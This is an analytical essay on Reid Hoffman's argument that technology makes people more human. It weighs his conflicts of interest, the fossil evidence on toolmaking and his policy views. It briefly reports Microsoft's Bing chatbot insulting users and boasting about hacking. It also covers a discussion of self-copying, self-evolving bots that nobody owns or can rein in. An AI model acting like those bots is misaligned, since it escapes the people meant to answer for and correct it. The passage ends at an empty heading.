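# Reid Hoffman's Atlantic essay "Technology Makes Us More Human"

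## How the essay came to be written and published

The Atlantic published "Technology Makes Us More Human", an essay by the American investor Reid Hoffman, in January 2023, two months after the chatbot ChatGPT became available to the public. Hoffman argues that making and using tools is what sets human beings apart. He sees artificial intelligence as the latest such tool, so he expects it to extend people's humanity rather than erode it.

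In *The ChatGPT Edition*, an issue of a personal newsletter, Mignolo (2023) quotes Hoffman's claim that through their tools people become "neither less human nor superhuman, nor post-human" but "more human". This thesis combines a claim about the past, that tools made humans what they are, with a forecast about a technology that most readers had known for about eight weeks. Hoffman needs both, but a reader can accept the history and still doubt the forecast.

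### ChatGPT in January 2023

ChatGPT is a program that people converse with in ordinary sentences. OpenAI, a research organisation founded in 2015, released it at the end of November 2022. More than a million people registered within five days, according to *Impromptu* (Hoffman, 2023), which Hoffman wrote that winter with the help of GPT-4, a later OpenAI model. By the start of February, OpenAI was reporting a hundred million monthly users. The essay came out during this growth, when many of its readers would have first tried ChatGPT only days or weeks before.

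ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its training text includes writing from public internet sources, which it uses to learn which words and parts of words tend to go together. When a user types a question, the model builds a reply by producing a likely continuation, a small piece at a time. OpenAI made ChatGPT by training one such model, GPT-3.5, further with human feedback. People judged sample answers, and the extra training pushed the model towards the kind they preferred. The resulting system could hold a conversation, whereas earlier models had mostly continued whatever text the user gave them.

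Hoffman uses the Gettysburg Address to illustrate the method's strengths and failings. If asked for the fifth sentence of Lincoln's speech, he writes, ChatGPT will almost certainly give a sentence from the speech, but probably the wrong one. He guesses it will give the ninth, because other writers quote the ninth more than any sentence except the first, so it appears more often in the training text. A person would find the speech and count, but the same program could turn the speech into lyrics for the rock band Rush and name the member who would sing them. Hoffman's explanation is a guess, not the result of an experiment, but the example gives a fair picture of ChatGPT as the essay's first readers knew it, fluent on almost any subject and unreliable on facts. He concludes that such models do not learn facts or principles that would let them reason, "or at least haven't yet". That qualification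 was wise, because later models can reason through problems much harder than counting sentences.

OpenAI had also tried to keep the system from producing abuse. It removed hate speech from some of the training data, built separate programs that flag toxic language, and trained its models on examples that people had labelled. These steps reduce bad outputs but do not eliminate them, as Hoffman acknowledges.

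People who tried ChatGPT had very different ideas of where it would lead. Hoffman (2023) writes, in a line his website prints under the essay's title, that techno-optimists who use it "see Star Trek", a future where the room for personal fulfilment is as vast as the universe. In the longer essay from which the magazine text came, he describes others who fear that machines will displace human beings, and that human agency (people's ability to make choices and act on them) will shrink or disappear as people adapt. Elsewhere in *Impromptu* he gives specific examples of these fears: job losses across several industries, companies using other people's work without consent, and a depressed person dying by suicide after consulting a language model.

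Hoffman called himself a techno-optimist, not a techno-utopian, at an event described in the Computer History Museum's *Humanity + AI*. In the longer essay he prefers "techno-humanist", his word for someone who thinks that technology and humanity belong together and that people should steer technology towards broad benefit.

### Hoffman's career and financial interests

Hoffman made his name as a co-founder of LinkedIn, the professional networking site. Microsoft bought the company in 2016, and by early 2023 he was a Microsoft director and a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, as Gulf News' *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman stepping down from OpenAI board* notes. He had invested in OpenAI and advised it since it began in 2015, according to Malay Mail (2023), and had also co-founded Inflection AI, a start-up working on similar technology.

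Hoffman also sat on OpenAI's board. The title of his farewell post, *My five years on the OpenAI board* (Hoffman, 2023), implies that he joined in about 2018. The post is dated 3 March 2023, five weeks after the date his website lists for the essay. So when The Atlantic published his case for AI, he was a director of both the company that made ChatGPT and a large company that was investing in it. He had also helped to start a competitor of OpenAI, and Greylock was funding firms that paid OpenAI for its tools, such as Tome, a maker of presentation software. According to a press profile quoted on the blog techyes, Hoffman sat on the boards of eleven technology companies, and Greylock had invested in at least 37 AI companies.

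Hoffman soon left OpenAI's board because of the overlap, though accounts of how that happened differ. He presented the departure as his own decision. NECN quotes him wondering whether the position might appear to lead to "differential economic advancement", and he added that OpenAI and its board had so far been careful to avoid conflicts. Eight months later, Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (2023) gave a different account, based on anonymous sources familiar with the matter. They said that Sam Altman, then OpenAI's chief executive, had asked Hoffman to leave and refused to reconsider, and that Hoffman resented it. Hoffman's public statement does not settle which account is correct.

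Fortune (2023) described these arrangements as lawful in a December article on AI boardrooms that covered Hoffman and two other investors. According to the article, the US ban on competitors sharing directors applied only to publicly traded corporations, which excluded OpenAI and Inflection. But it suggested that the conflicts might violate principles of good corporate governance.

Hoffman's financial interests should count very little against the essay's account of the past. Whether stone tools helped to shape the human brain has to be judged from fossils and artefacts, and his shareholdings have no bearing on the answer. His convictions may also have led to his investments, rather than the other way round. He had put money into OpenAI seven years before ChatGPT, and Greylock, by his account, had been backing AI start-ups for more than a decade.

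His interests matter more when he discusses what companies and governments should do. In the longer essay, Hoffman warns against pre-emptive bans on AI algorithms and writes that "Big Tech actually needs to get bigger". As a Microsoft director, he stood to gain if readers agreed, so it is reasonable to want support for such claims from someone with less at stake. Hoffman did disclose a good deal to readers of the book. He calls himself one of OpenAI's "original funders" in the introduction, and he mentions his seat on the Microsoft board in a one-line footnote to the passage on Microsoft's investment.

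The ties have lasted. Masters of Scale's *Reid Hoffman says the AI race is not a cage match*, an interview from June 2026, introduces Hoffman as an investor in both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. Among the highlights of his decade as a Microsoft director, he named "facilitating conversations of trust between OpenAI and Microsoft", which suggests he played a more active part in that partnership than the footnote conveys. He also said he would not stand for re-election so that he could concentrate on his drug discovery company, Manas AI. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board*, reports that he is due to leave in December 2026.

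### From a light-bulb joke to the magazine

Hoffman traces his enthusiasm for language models to a joke from some months before ChatGPT's release. In July 2022 he had access to GPT-4, which became public the following year, and he asked it how many restaurant inspectors it takes to change a light bulb. He knew GPT-3's answer to the same question: only one, but the light bulb has to want to change. That is the stock punchline about psychologists, and it makes no sense for restaurant inspectors. GPT-4 answered that it takes four, the last of whom writes a citation for using the wrong wattage. It then wrote versions in the style of the comedian Jerry Seinfeld and the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein.

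The hosts of a Fortune podcast (2023) later called these jokes Hoffman's own little Turing test, after the proposal that a machine passes for intelligent if a judge cannot tell its answers from a person's. It was a weak test, since it relied on one man's opinion of a few replies. Hoffman was impressed that the new model could give an apt reply to a set-up that was unusual for such jokes, and he found the same versatility when he asked for summaries, translations, computer code and poems. He predicted that within a few years a tool like this would be "somewhere between useful and essential" to most professionals. Readers of the essay in January 2023 could not check his impression of the model for themselves. They could try ChatGPT, but it ran on the older GPT-3.5, and Hoffman had spent half a year with the stronger system.

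After some weeks of this, Hoffman decided to write a book about GPT-4 with GPT-4 as his collaborator. He hesitated because the field was moving so fast that the book would be out of date before he began it. So he planned a "travelog", an informal record of one person's exploration that would not claim to be complete. Hoffman places the decision a month before the release of ChatGPT, which would be around the end of October 2022, before most people had heard of the technology. He does not say exactly when he wrote the essay, but the Star Trek line mentions ChatGPT, so at least that line dates from the end of November or later.

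On 12 January 2023, Hoffman (2023) introduced "Fireside Chatbots", a series in which he talked with ChatGPT about AI. The series was an early public trial of the format he used throughout the book, in which a person asks questions and a language model answers. Late in the month, Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, announced a further investment, which Hoffman puts at $10 billion. Hoffman's website lists "Technology Makes Us More Human" under 28 January.

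In February, Microsoft unveiled a version of its search engine Bing that included a variant of ChatGPT, and news stories soon described the chatbot insulting users and boasting about its ability to hack. Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board, reports the episode in *Impromptu* and quotes the explanation of the company's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that such behaviour was "clearly part of the learning process". Hoffman grants that the incidents raise questions that will persist. People who read the essay in its first weeks thus had a fresh example of a chatbot behaving badly.

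Hoffman kept publishing during this time. His archive of posts lists "Amplified Intelligence" on 26 February, "AI's AHA Moment" on 28 February and his farewell to OpenAI's board on 3 March. *Impromptu*, subtitled "Amplifying Our Humanity Through AI", came out on 15 March, according to PrometheusRoot's entry on it.

### The excerpt and the longer essay

At the start of the tenth chapter of *Impromptu*, Hoffman says that The Atlantic ran an excerpt in January from an essay he had written on how technology makes people more human, and that he now wants to discuss "the larger essay" with GPT-4. He alternates his own prose with his questions to the model and its replies, some of which he marks as edited for length. The chapter's title, "Homo Techne", is his proposed name for the human species, which he defines by its tools.

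The chapter changes the magazine text as well as adding to it. It opens with a 1923 magazine cover that shows a flying car, and it lacks both the Star Trek sentence and the line Mignolo quotes about becoming neither less human nor superhuman. Hoffman either rewrote the essay for the book or left parts of it out. A passage found only in the chapter is good evidence of what he thought in early 2023, but not of what readers of The Atlantic saw. The replies from GPT-4 are even further removed from the magazine text.

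Both versions state the central idea in almost the same words. Mignolo quotes Hoffman calling technology "the thing that makes us us", and in the chapter Hoffman complains that people treat it as a dehumanising force "instead of the thing that makes us, us". The phrase comes at the end of several pages in the chapter on stone tools, fire and the growth of the human brain.

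## The argument from human evolution

Those pages hold the reasoning behind the slogan. Hoffman never sets it out formally, and he develops much of it by questioning GPT-4, but in order it runs roughly like this:

1. Developing technology is humanity's defining feature.
2. Tools drove the growth of the human brain and of social life.
3. *Homo techne*, from the Greek word for craft, is therefore a better name for the species than *Homo sapiens*, the wise human.
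4. New tools, AI included, will make people more human still.

In the Atlantic version, Hoffman states his conclusion in the line about becoming "neither less human nor superhuman, nor post-human". In the longer essay, he writes that the people of 2060 will "arguably be more human than us, not less" because of the changes they will have undergone.

Hoffman argues that people stand apart because they turn their intelligence into technologies that extend their minds, bodies and social lives. He does not deny that people are unusually clever, but says a species that "just sat around thinking all day" would be a very different animal. His examples of technologies at the Computer History Museum event were fire, the wheel, the printing press, electricity and AI.

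The new name is a matter of taste. Archaeologists can check the claims about toolmaking and the brain, which hold up fairly well with some corrections. The inference from those claims to AI making people more human is much weaker.

### Lucy and the age of toolmaking

Lucy is the partial skeleton of a small, upright-walking creature that died about 3.2 million years ago. Donald Johanson found her in Ethiopia in 1974. She belonged to *Australopithecus afarensis*, a species outside the human genus, *Homo*, but Johanson subtitled his book about her "The Beginnings of Humankind". Hoffman takes this to mean that people had come to define their species by tool use instead of brainpower. He then extends the story to cover "about seven million years" of tool users who walked on two legs but did not yet have large brains.

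Lucy is weak evidence for this, because Johanson's team found no stone tools with her. She became famous for walking upright with a brain not much bigger than a chimpanzee's, and the subtitle fits that discovery even without tools.

Hoffman could have used better evidence. The oldest known stone tools come from Lomekwi 3, a site in Kenya, and are about 3.3 million years old, slightly older than Lucy. In *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, Key (2026) describes large sharp flakes suitable for cutting, along with pounding tools. Lucy's species is among the hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) that could have made the Lomekwi tools, though researchers more often credit another, *Kenyanthropus platyops*. In *Dikika*, on the French website Hominides, Christian (2015) attributes cut marks on bones about 3.4 million years old to a stone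 tool.

*Assessing the subsistence strategies of the earliest North African inhabitants* (2023) notes that some researchers doubt that the Lomekwi tools belong to the layer used to date them. According to *Nut Cracking Tools Used by Captive Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (2016), the only hominins known from the time assigned to the tools had brains no bigger than those of living African apes. If the date is right, toolmaking would have come before the growth of the brain, as Hoffman's argument requires.

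Hoffman's figure of seven million years goes back roughly to the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, but no tools survive from anywhere near that time. Key thinks the earliest hominins could probably use tools about as well as chimpanzees do, because that is the simplest way to explain why both lines have the ability. He also estimates, from the spacing of known sites, that deliberate stone flaking began about 3.9 million years ago. Hominins may have cut meat with naturally sharp stones or splinters of bone before that.

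In *Parsimony, homology and the continuity of stone tool use*, Proffitt, Reeves and Bandini (2026) dispute the reasoning from shared ancestry. They argue that if people and chimpanzees inherited stone tool use from a common ancestor, both lines must have continued it ever since. Yet among living chimpanzees it seems almost entirely confined to the western subspecies, and bonobos, which are just as closely related to people, hardly use stone tools at all. On the human side there is a gap of some three million years, and the archaeological record covers a little under half of Hoffman's seven million years. They think it more likely that stone tool use began several times in different places, although they do not rule out a tool-using ancestor.

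### Olduvai and the toolmakers who died out

Hoffman next asks GPT-4 about Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania. The model describes it as a site of some of the earliest stone tool use, about two million years ago, and suggests that shaping stones and butchering animals encouraged planning and fine control of the hands. The Oldowan, a way of making tools by striking flakes from a larger stone, is named after the gorge. But Key puts the first known Oldowan tools at Nyayanga in Kenya, about 2.9 million years ago. At another Kenyan site, Namorotukunan, hominins made such tools from 2.75 to 2.44 million years ago while the climate and landscape changed, according to *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin* (2025).

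An earlier date for the first stone tools doesn't weaken Hoffman's argument, since tools would have had longer to influence human evolution. The knowledge of how to make them also seems to have lasted, which supports his case. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (2025) reports no sign that hominins lost the skill between its origin, 3.0 to 3.3 million years ago, and the appearance of more elaborate tools about 1.8 million years ago.

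The problem with this argument is that early humans may not have been the only toolmakers. At Nyayanga, excavators found a molar of *Paranthropus*, a heavy-jawed relative of early humans, alongside Oldowan tools and a butchered hippopotamus. Key counts up to fifteen kinds of hominin that lived at some point during the Oldowan. A tooth among tools does not prove that its owner made them, and *What the eastern African stone tool evidence tells us* (2026) warns against assuming so. Still, many researchers now think *Paranthropus* did make tools. If so, toolmaking was not enough to make a creature human, because *Paranthropus* had tools for perhaps a million years, kept its huge teeth, and died out without becoming anything like a modern person.

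### How tools and bodies shaped each other

Hoffman calls tool use "the very thing that stimulated and supported our cognitive evolution". GPT-4, asked whether it agrees, replies that this is hard to establish for certain, then describes a general consensus that tools played a significant part.

Key's review explains how such an effect could work. Suppose some members of a group use a new tool well and get more food from it. They leave more descendants, so any genes that helped them do so become more common. Later generations are then better at using the tool, depend on it more, and have more reason to improve it. Researchers call this loop gene-culture co-evolution. In the best-known case, which is recent, several populations that took up herding evolved the ability to digest milk as adults.

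The fossil evidence that stone tools shaped human evolution is clearer for the hand than for the brain. A palm bone from *Homo erectus*, 1.42 million years old, has a small projection that steadies the base of the middle finger under heavy loads. Large hand-axes, which demand a forceful grip, appeared about 1.8 million years ago. Perhaps this feature of the hand made hand-axes possible, or perhaps generations of using hand-axes favoured people who had it. Key calls this a "chicken and egg" problem and expects it to be difficult to solve. He also links thought and language to Stone Age culture, but the causes run both ways, and Hoffman describes only the direction in which tools came first and shaped the mind.

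Fire probably affected human evolution in a similar way. GPT-4's text in the chapter lists its benefits as cooked food, warmth, protection from predators and a place to gather, and mentions a suggestion that talk around the fire helped language develop. The evidence for fire is much later than the evidence for stone tools. In Key's account, hominins may have used fire between 1.5 and 1 million years ago and certainly did by 780,000 years ago. Cooking softened food, so people could manage with smaller teeth and weaker jaws, which then made cooking necessary.

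That dependence complicates the optimistic account, because as people's diet improved, they lost the physical traits needed to eat rougher food. Hoffman acknowledges that progress did harm, but he focuses on other examples. He writes that taming fire involved "a lot of death and disaster", that the larger brain led to women dying in childbirth, and that stone, fire and intelligence all gave people new ways to kill each other.

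### Other animals with tools

Many animals use stones. Chimpanzees in the Taï Forest of Ivory Coast have cracked nuts with them for about 4,300 years, and capuchin monkeys in one Brazilian park have used stone tools for about 3,000. Sea otters break shellfish open with stones, and several kinds of bird throw stones at eggs. Proffitt and colleagues also describe long-tailed macaques that began using stones to get food when the Covid-19 pandemic kept away the tourists who fed them. Nobody had previously seen that subspecies use tools.

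So tool use alone cannot be humanity's defining feature. Proffitt and his colleagues say the defining feature is how extensively humans use tools, and point out that every living human community has them. Key stresses how heavily people depend on knowledge built up by earlier generations. Hoffman can accept both points, because he writes about technological innovation and does not claim that only humans use tools. But his claim then becomes one of degree, that people differ from capuchins in how much they invent, pass on and rely on.

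Hoffman's conclusion that technology makes us more human is most plausible when argued from human evolution. If a greater reliance on technology separates people from other animals, more technology widens that separation, which can seem like becoming more human.

### What "more human" could mean

A trait can distinguish humans from other species without making people who have more of it more human. Language is at least as distinctive of people as technology, and nobody thinks that a woman who speaks five languages is more human than her neighbour who speaks one. If technology were a measure of humanity, an engineer with a smartphone would be more human than a farmer without one. Hoffman doesn't claim this and would surely reject it. However, he needs to explain why the comparison is absurd between two people alive today but valid between people today and people in 2060.

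Hoffman comes closest to giving a reason for his claim when he discusses the arts. Universities tend to treat the arts as the most essential form of human expression and separate them from the sciences, but he asks which arts do not depend on pencils, printing presses, paint, pianos, microphones or computers. He makes a similar point about work, religion and community, where he thinks people have far more ways to find a purpose than they had 600 or even 30 years ago. On this reading, people become more human when they can do more of what people characteristically do.

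That is a sensible idea, and probably the one Hoffman cares about most. It has exceptions, since a person can sing or dance without equipment. His own remark about music also limits it. He writes that electric guitars and vinyl records did not invent love songs, and only made them "more accessible (and louder)", so the feeling behind the songs came before those tools. Fossils cannot tell us whether a new tool will lead people to write more songs or to stop because a machine will do it, since that depends on the tool and how people use it.

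The sentence about 2060 suggests something broader, because it makes the changes themselves the reason people will be more human. GPT-4 restates the argument this way, saying we become "more human because we're adapting and evolving as a species", and Hoffman moves on to his next question without objecting. But if by 2060 most people let software write their letters, pick their friends and make their decisions, technology would have changed them a great deal, so by this test they too would be more human. No outcome could count against the claim, so we learn nothing from it about life in 2060.

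When farmers in West Africa cleared forest for crops, they gave mosquitoes more places to breed. The sickle-cell variant spread as a result, because it protects against malaria. Key cites this as a standard case of culture acting on genes. The variant also causes a serious blood disease in people who inherit it from both parents. Farming changed these people's biology, but few people would welcome the change as making them more human, and it is hard to see what that description would add.

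The futurist Jamais Cascio reached a very similar position twelve years earlier. *Not Giving Up* (Cascio, 2011) argues that technologies "make us more human" and that future ones will make people neither inhuman nor posthuman. Cascio was answering both those who wanted to give up dangerous technologies, such as the computer scientist Bill Joy, and those who expected people to turn into something beyond human, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He thought both groups encouraged people to believe that they had no say in the matter. He is more open than Hoffman about the weak point in their shared position. What it means to be human is flexible, he writes, and people change it every day by changing their technology. But if the meaning keeps changing, there is no fixed standard by which people in 2060 could be judged more human than people in 2023.

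In 1907 the French philosopher Henri Bergson suggested *Homo faber*, the human who makes things, as a truer name for our species than *Homo sapiens*. Hoffman makes much the same point about the past with his own term and adds a forecast.

Hoffman himself weakens the forecast in the chapter. GPT-4 lists several attitudes to technology, including the view that "more or less human" is a false choice and that people should ask how technology changes the way they deal with one another. Hoffman then sums up by saying that technology can help people to be more human, threaten their humanity, or be the core of who they already are, and that this can vary "from situation to situation". This position is much more believable than the forecast, but it differs from it, because if technology sometimes threatens people's humanity, its long history cannot guarantee that AI will add to it.

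### Why more human need not mean better

Hoffman's argument does not show that becoming "more human" is good, although most readers will take the phrase as praise. He partly admits this, writing that technologies have always amplified bad emotions and behaviour too, and that these are "just as essentially human" as kindness, empathy and reason. A world with more fraud could therefore be more human in his sense, and he invites readers to imagine what scammers could do with deepfakes and instant translation.

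Hoffman's term "techno-humanist" obscures this gap by combining a description of people with the goal of broad benefit. The description doesn't support the goal, since a swindler belongs to *Homo techne* as much as a nurse does. Hoffman does say that technologies are "never neutral", because people build values and purposes into them. A car is built for fast, effortless movement whatever its driver wants, so it affects the world differently from a bicycle. If that is right, people have to judge each tool by what its makers designed it to do, and the fact that humans have always made tools is little help in deciding whether to welcome this one.

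In *Superagency*, the 2025 book he wrote with Greg Beato, Hoffman separates the two ideas better. According to Thrive Global, Hoffman and Beato ask whether AI could help people become nicer, more patient and more generous, and call the resulting world "superhumane". "Humane" is openly a word of praise, so readers know what the book promises. Hoffman also softens his renaming of the species. In *The Techno-Humanist Compass*, an excerpt from the book, he writes that people are *Homo techne* "at least as much as" *Homo sapiens*. He proposes there to guide decisions about technology by whether it increases human agency. This version of his argument is an improvement because it could turn out to be false, since a technology that left most people with fewer real choices would fail the test.

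### Tools that act without a user

A stone flake does nothing until somebody uses it. The evolutionary loop depends on this, because the hominin who cut meat well also ate it and had more children. A writer who uses a language model to improve a draft is in a roughly similar position. Software that does a whole task unsupervised is harder to fit into this argument, since the person it works for may exercise no skill and make few choices.

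Hoffman distinguished AI that amplifies what people can do from autonomous AI when the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him on 9 May 2023, less than four months after the essay appeared. In Conversations with Tyler's *Reid Hoffman on the Possibilities of AI* (2023), he is enthusiastic about the first kind and thinks society should "just do it". When Cowen asks about bots that earn money and belong to nobody, Hoffman replies that autonomy is "one of the lines that we have to cross carefully". He thinks autonomous systems and self-improving code need much more care. He expects one of the earliest regulations to require that some person own and answer for every AI.

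Cowen doubts that anyone could enforce this. A bot's owner might die or go bankrupt, or the bot might arrive from abroad with no traceable source, and bots that copy themselves would multiply. Hoffman concedes that people could already set up a self-sustaining bot, but he describes the bots of the time as "more tools" than creatures. He does not think society should give such bots legal rights. He then raises the case of a self-evolving bot that somebody has let loose in the wild and says, "We should go capture it or kill it today."

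Hoffman plainly thinks that some AI systems, unlike a printing press, would stop being tools in the sense his argument requires, but the longer essay has no test for when that happens. He returns to the problem in 2025, when he asks what becomes of human agency once systems "do become capable of replacing us entirely". He answers that people should start using the technology early and help to shape it, rather than try to slow it down. That might be good advice on how to prepare for such systems, but a system able to replace its user has no obvious place in a history of tools that made their users more capable.

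## The argument from modern history, and its place in the book Impromptu

Hoffman has better evidence for the last hundred years than for the Stone Age, because governments and doctors kept records of how long people lived and what they died of. He discusses this period in the tenth chapter of *Impromptu*, where his dialogue with GPT-4 also includes several objections.

Hoffman argues that people in the early twentieth century had good reasons to hate technology but kept inventing, and that their descendants are much better off as a result.

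### The flying car of 1923

In May 1923 the magazine *Science and Invention* put "The Automobile of 1973" on its cover. Hugo Gernsback, who later founded the first science fiction magazine, had imagined a seven-seat "helicar" for suburban commuters. Hoffman thinks it looks like a giant Tylenol capsule. It would rise above traffic on a retractable propeller and drive on two wheels, with gyroscopes to keep it upright.

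Gernsback's date was at least half a century too early. In 2023, Hoffman could still say only that companies such as Joby Aviation were close to building something like it. But Hoffman admires the fact that anyone dreamed of it so soon after the First World War. Tanks, warplanes and poison gas contributed to that war's 23 million deaths, by his count. Influenza, which soldiers and travellers spread by ship and rail, then killed 20 to 50 million more. Hoffman thinks people could reasonably have turned against innovation. Instead, Americans built electric grids, telephone systems, radio networks and roads.

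Hoffman grants that not everyone was hopeful. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot", and its robots wipe out the human race. But he agrees with GPT-4's claim that optimism won. GPT-4 also wrote that this optimism "paid off".

Whether the decision to keep inventing turned out well depends on when we judge it. The stock market crashed in 1929 and mass unemployment followed. By 1945 a second world war had killed far more people than the first, with better aircraft and finally with atomic bombs. The optimists of 1923 look much wiser from 2023 than they did from 1945, but the results by 2023 also reflect many other decisions.

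Governments made one of those decisions in 1925, when they signed the Geneva Protocol, which prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Hoffman lists poison gas among the war's horrors but doesn't mention the protocol. The generation he holds up as a model wired its houses and also outlawed one of its worst inventions. The ban did not always hold, and Italy used gas in Ethiopia ten years later. Still, it is a more useful precedent for AI than the helicar, because it shows people welcoming most of what chemistry offered while forbidding one use of it.

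### Longer lives, smartphones and cleaner air

Hoffman's best figure, taken from a 2021 article by the writer Steven Johnson, is that the average human lifespan has doubled in a hundred years. Hoffman calls this perhaps the greatest accomplishment in human history. Much of the gain comes from fewer children dying, so it doesn't mean that adults live twice as long as they used to. He also cites a halving of child mortality over about thirty years, though this partly overlaps with the gain in lifespan. His other examples are a steep fall in global poverty and the speed with which companies developed Covid-19 vaccines.

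Hoffman writes that technology was "central" to longer lives, and he names antibiotics and vaccines. He also follows Johnson in crediting "equally important policy choices, advocacy campaigns, and regulatory interventions". If these were equally important, the doubling of lifespan is not evidence for technology alone. A vaccine, for example, only helps if somebody pays for it, delivers it and persuades parents to accept it.

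The same is true of his figure for air pollution. Hoffman writes that combined emissions of six common pollutants have fallen by 78 percent in the United States since the Clean Air Act of 1970. That law required the government to limit pollution, and carmakers began fitting catalytic converters in the mid-1970s to meet the limits. Technology deserves some of the credit, since engineers cleaned up the exhaust, but manufacturers had little reason to fit the device until the law made them. Much of the pollution had come from the cars and power stations whose spread in the 1920s Hoffman celebrates. The figure does give reason for optimism, as he intends, but mostly about regulation.

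Smartphones are more like AI than vaccines are, but Hoffman offers no comparable measurement for them. He calls the phone a "cyber-appendage" that improves people's memory and helps them make better-informed decisions. He says anyone who uses one regularly is a "dramatically enhanced version" of the person they were in 2005. That may be true of finding the way in a strange city, but it is harder to believe of concentration, and he gives no evidence that would settle the matter.

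In the book's conclusion, Hoffman does acknowledge some of the harms. He cites a Statista figure of about $8.4 trillion a year for the global cost of cybercrime, and a National Safety Council estimate that drivers who text cause nearly 400,000 injuries a year in the United States. He argues that people accept these losses because they find their phones so useful, but some of the people harmed, such as a cyclist hit by a texting driver, did not agree to that trade.

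### Who shares in the gains

GPT-4's responses include two objections that bear directly on this history. When Hoffman asks about times when fears of technology came true, the response includes workers in the Industrial Revolution who thought that machines would take away their livelihoods, and adds that "in some cases they were right". Hoffman doesn't reply to this, and his next paragraph is about how much the modern world would astonish Gernsback. When displaced workers come up again in GPT-4's responses later in the chapter, he observes, correctly, that humanity has been at similar turning points before, but that would have been little comfort to the workers displaced at the time, such as handloom weavers in 1820.

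He takes more interest in the objection about inequality. GPT-4 writes that life expectancy is still much lower in some parts of the world, and that smartphones can leave people who cannot afford them further behind. Hoffman calls this "a very important point" and asks how new technology could spread the benefits. Its answer lists telemedicine, online learning, and AI that helps with diagnosis or adapts lessons to each pupil. All of these could help, but Hoffman does not ask who would pay for them, or why a company would build them for customers with no money. GPT-4's statement that society has to make sure technology benefits everyone is closer to this problem.

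The model's criticism is gentle. Its point about inequality follows a statement that it doesn't "necessarily disagree" with anything Hoffman has written, and Hoffman chooses the questions.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make the objection much more forcefully in *Power and Progress*, published in 2023, soon after *Impromptu*. They conclude from a thousand years of history that new technology does not spread prosperity automatically. Who benefits depends on who has the power to decide what gets built and how to divide the proceeds. In the early decades of industrial Britain, factory owners grew rich while most workers' wages barely rose. Workers did better later, once they had unions and political rights, and once newer industries needed their skills.

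Crooked Timber's *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* (2023) quotes their complaint that the world has become "infused" with the techno-optimism of men like Bill Gates and Elon Musk, who would have everyone innovate now and "iron out the rough edges later". One of their examples is the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where an unseen inspector could watch everyone inside. They point out that it was a factory before it was a prison. It would have amplified what an owner could do, at the expense of the people he watched.

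Hoffman, like Acemoglu and Johnson, wants the gains from technology to reach people broadly, and he never quite claims that they spread by themselves. He differs from them on how to spread the gains. He relies mostly on access, and expects that if millions of people can use AI and report its faults, they will help shape it and share in what it produces. Acemoglu and Johnson would ask what bargaining power those people have. A translator can use ChatGPT, but so can her clients, who may then stop hiring her. The evidence of the last two centuries favors Acemoglu and Johnson, because access to a machine has rarely been enough to give workers a share of what it earns.

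### Regulation, bans and the size of companies

Hoffman's policy advice starts from the view that technologies are never neutral, so companies cannot escape responsibility by blaming people who misuse their products. He also argues that no one should reject a technology merely because it can do harm, since painkillers can too. He wants "appropriate regulatory frameworks", and the book's conclusion is blunter: "Zero regulation is only possible in a world where there is zero progress."

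His examples there are everyday hazards. Fire led to rules about where people may put a barbecue, and building codes cover bathrooms in detail because more than 400 Americans a day injure themselves in baths and showers. In cases like these, lawmakers could learn from accidents before writing the rules. Hoffman hopes they will be as patient with AI and avoid a "legislate-fast-and-break-things mindset". Learning from accidents suits hazards that hurt people one at a time, but it is much less suited to a failure that harms millions of people before anyone can respond. He and his critics most need to settle whether AI could fail like that.

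Hoffman gives two arguments against strict rules made in advance. Pre-emptive bans on algorithms would "lock in the status quo" along with its injustices, and a demand for perfect accuracy would hold machines to a standard that no existing system meets. The second argument is sound. If a bank's loan officers discriminate, a program that discriminates less is an improvement even though it still makes mistakes. The first argument works only if the program is fairer than the officers. A program trained on their past decisions may copy their prejudices and apply them to more people, so someone has to check it before the bank uses it. Hoffman seems to accept this, because he quotes Sam Altman's statement that efforts like OpenAI's should submit to independent audits before they release new systems. His position is therefore closer to advance regulation than his remarks about bans suggest.

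The call for Big Tech to grow is the least persuasive part of the chapter. Hoffman reasons that problems as large as climate change need solutions on the same scale, but a large solution doesn't have to come from a larger company. The Clean Air Act applied to every carmaker in the country without needing any of them to grow. His advice also fits badly with the book's conclusion, in which he praises OpenAI for wanting AI to be a "decentralized, personally empowering force". Even if hundreds of millions of people use a tool, control over it isn't decentralized when a handful of companies own it and set the terms.

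### From the essay to the copilot

The book's subtitle, "Amplifying Our Humanity Through AI", restates the essay's thesis as a goal. Hoffman explains it in the introduction with a pun, saying that people have an "AHA!" moment when they come to see GPT-4 as "Amplifying Human Abilities". He compares the model to a copilot, and his website uses the same word for GPT-4's part in writing the book. He argues that a person who lets GPT-4 do all the work gets less from it than one who supplies judgment and direction.

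Steven Mintz, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, gives Hoffman a good example. Within months of ChatGPT's release, Mintz was requiring his seminar students to write their essays with it. They brought their prompts and its replies to class for discussion, and they handed in each final paper with a log of the changes they had made to ChatGPT's text. Students had to do some thinking of their own to produce the log. ChatGPT was a copilot in that seminar because Mintz designed the assignments that way, and it would have written the whole essay for a student who asked.

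Hoffman acknowledges that seeing AI as an amplifier "isn't a given" but a choice. This is a change from the essay's forecast about the people of 2060. His conclusion even describes a future in which technology has changed people enormously, but which he does not consider a win. Everyone is safe and well fed, and AI writes their love letters, picks their homes and tells them when to have children. GPT-4, imitating Henry David Thoreau, has an inhabitant complain that the machines have made people "their pupils and their pets".

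His remedy is for people to demand more of themselves as AI systems require less of them. He is optimistic that they will, because he believes that whenever technology has spared people work, it has always freed them to do other work. The dishwasher may be a counterexample. The remedy also requires the most self-discipline when AI makes it easiest to do without any. Mintz's students had a teacher to hold them to it, but most people using AI at home do not.

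### How Hoffman restated the thesis from 2023 to 2026

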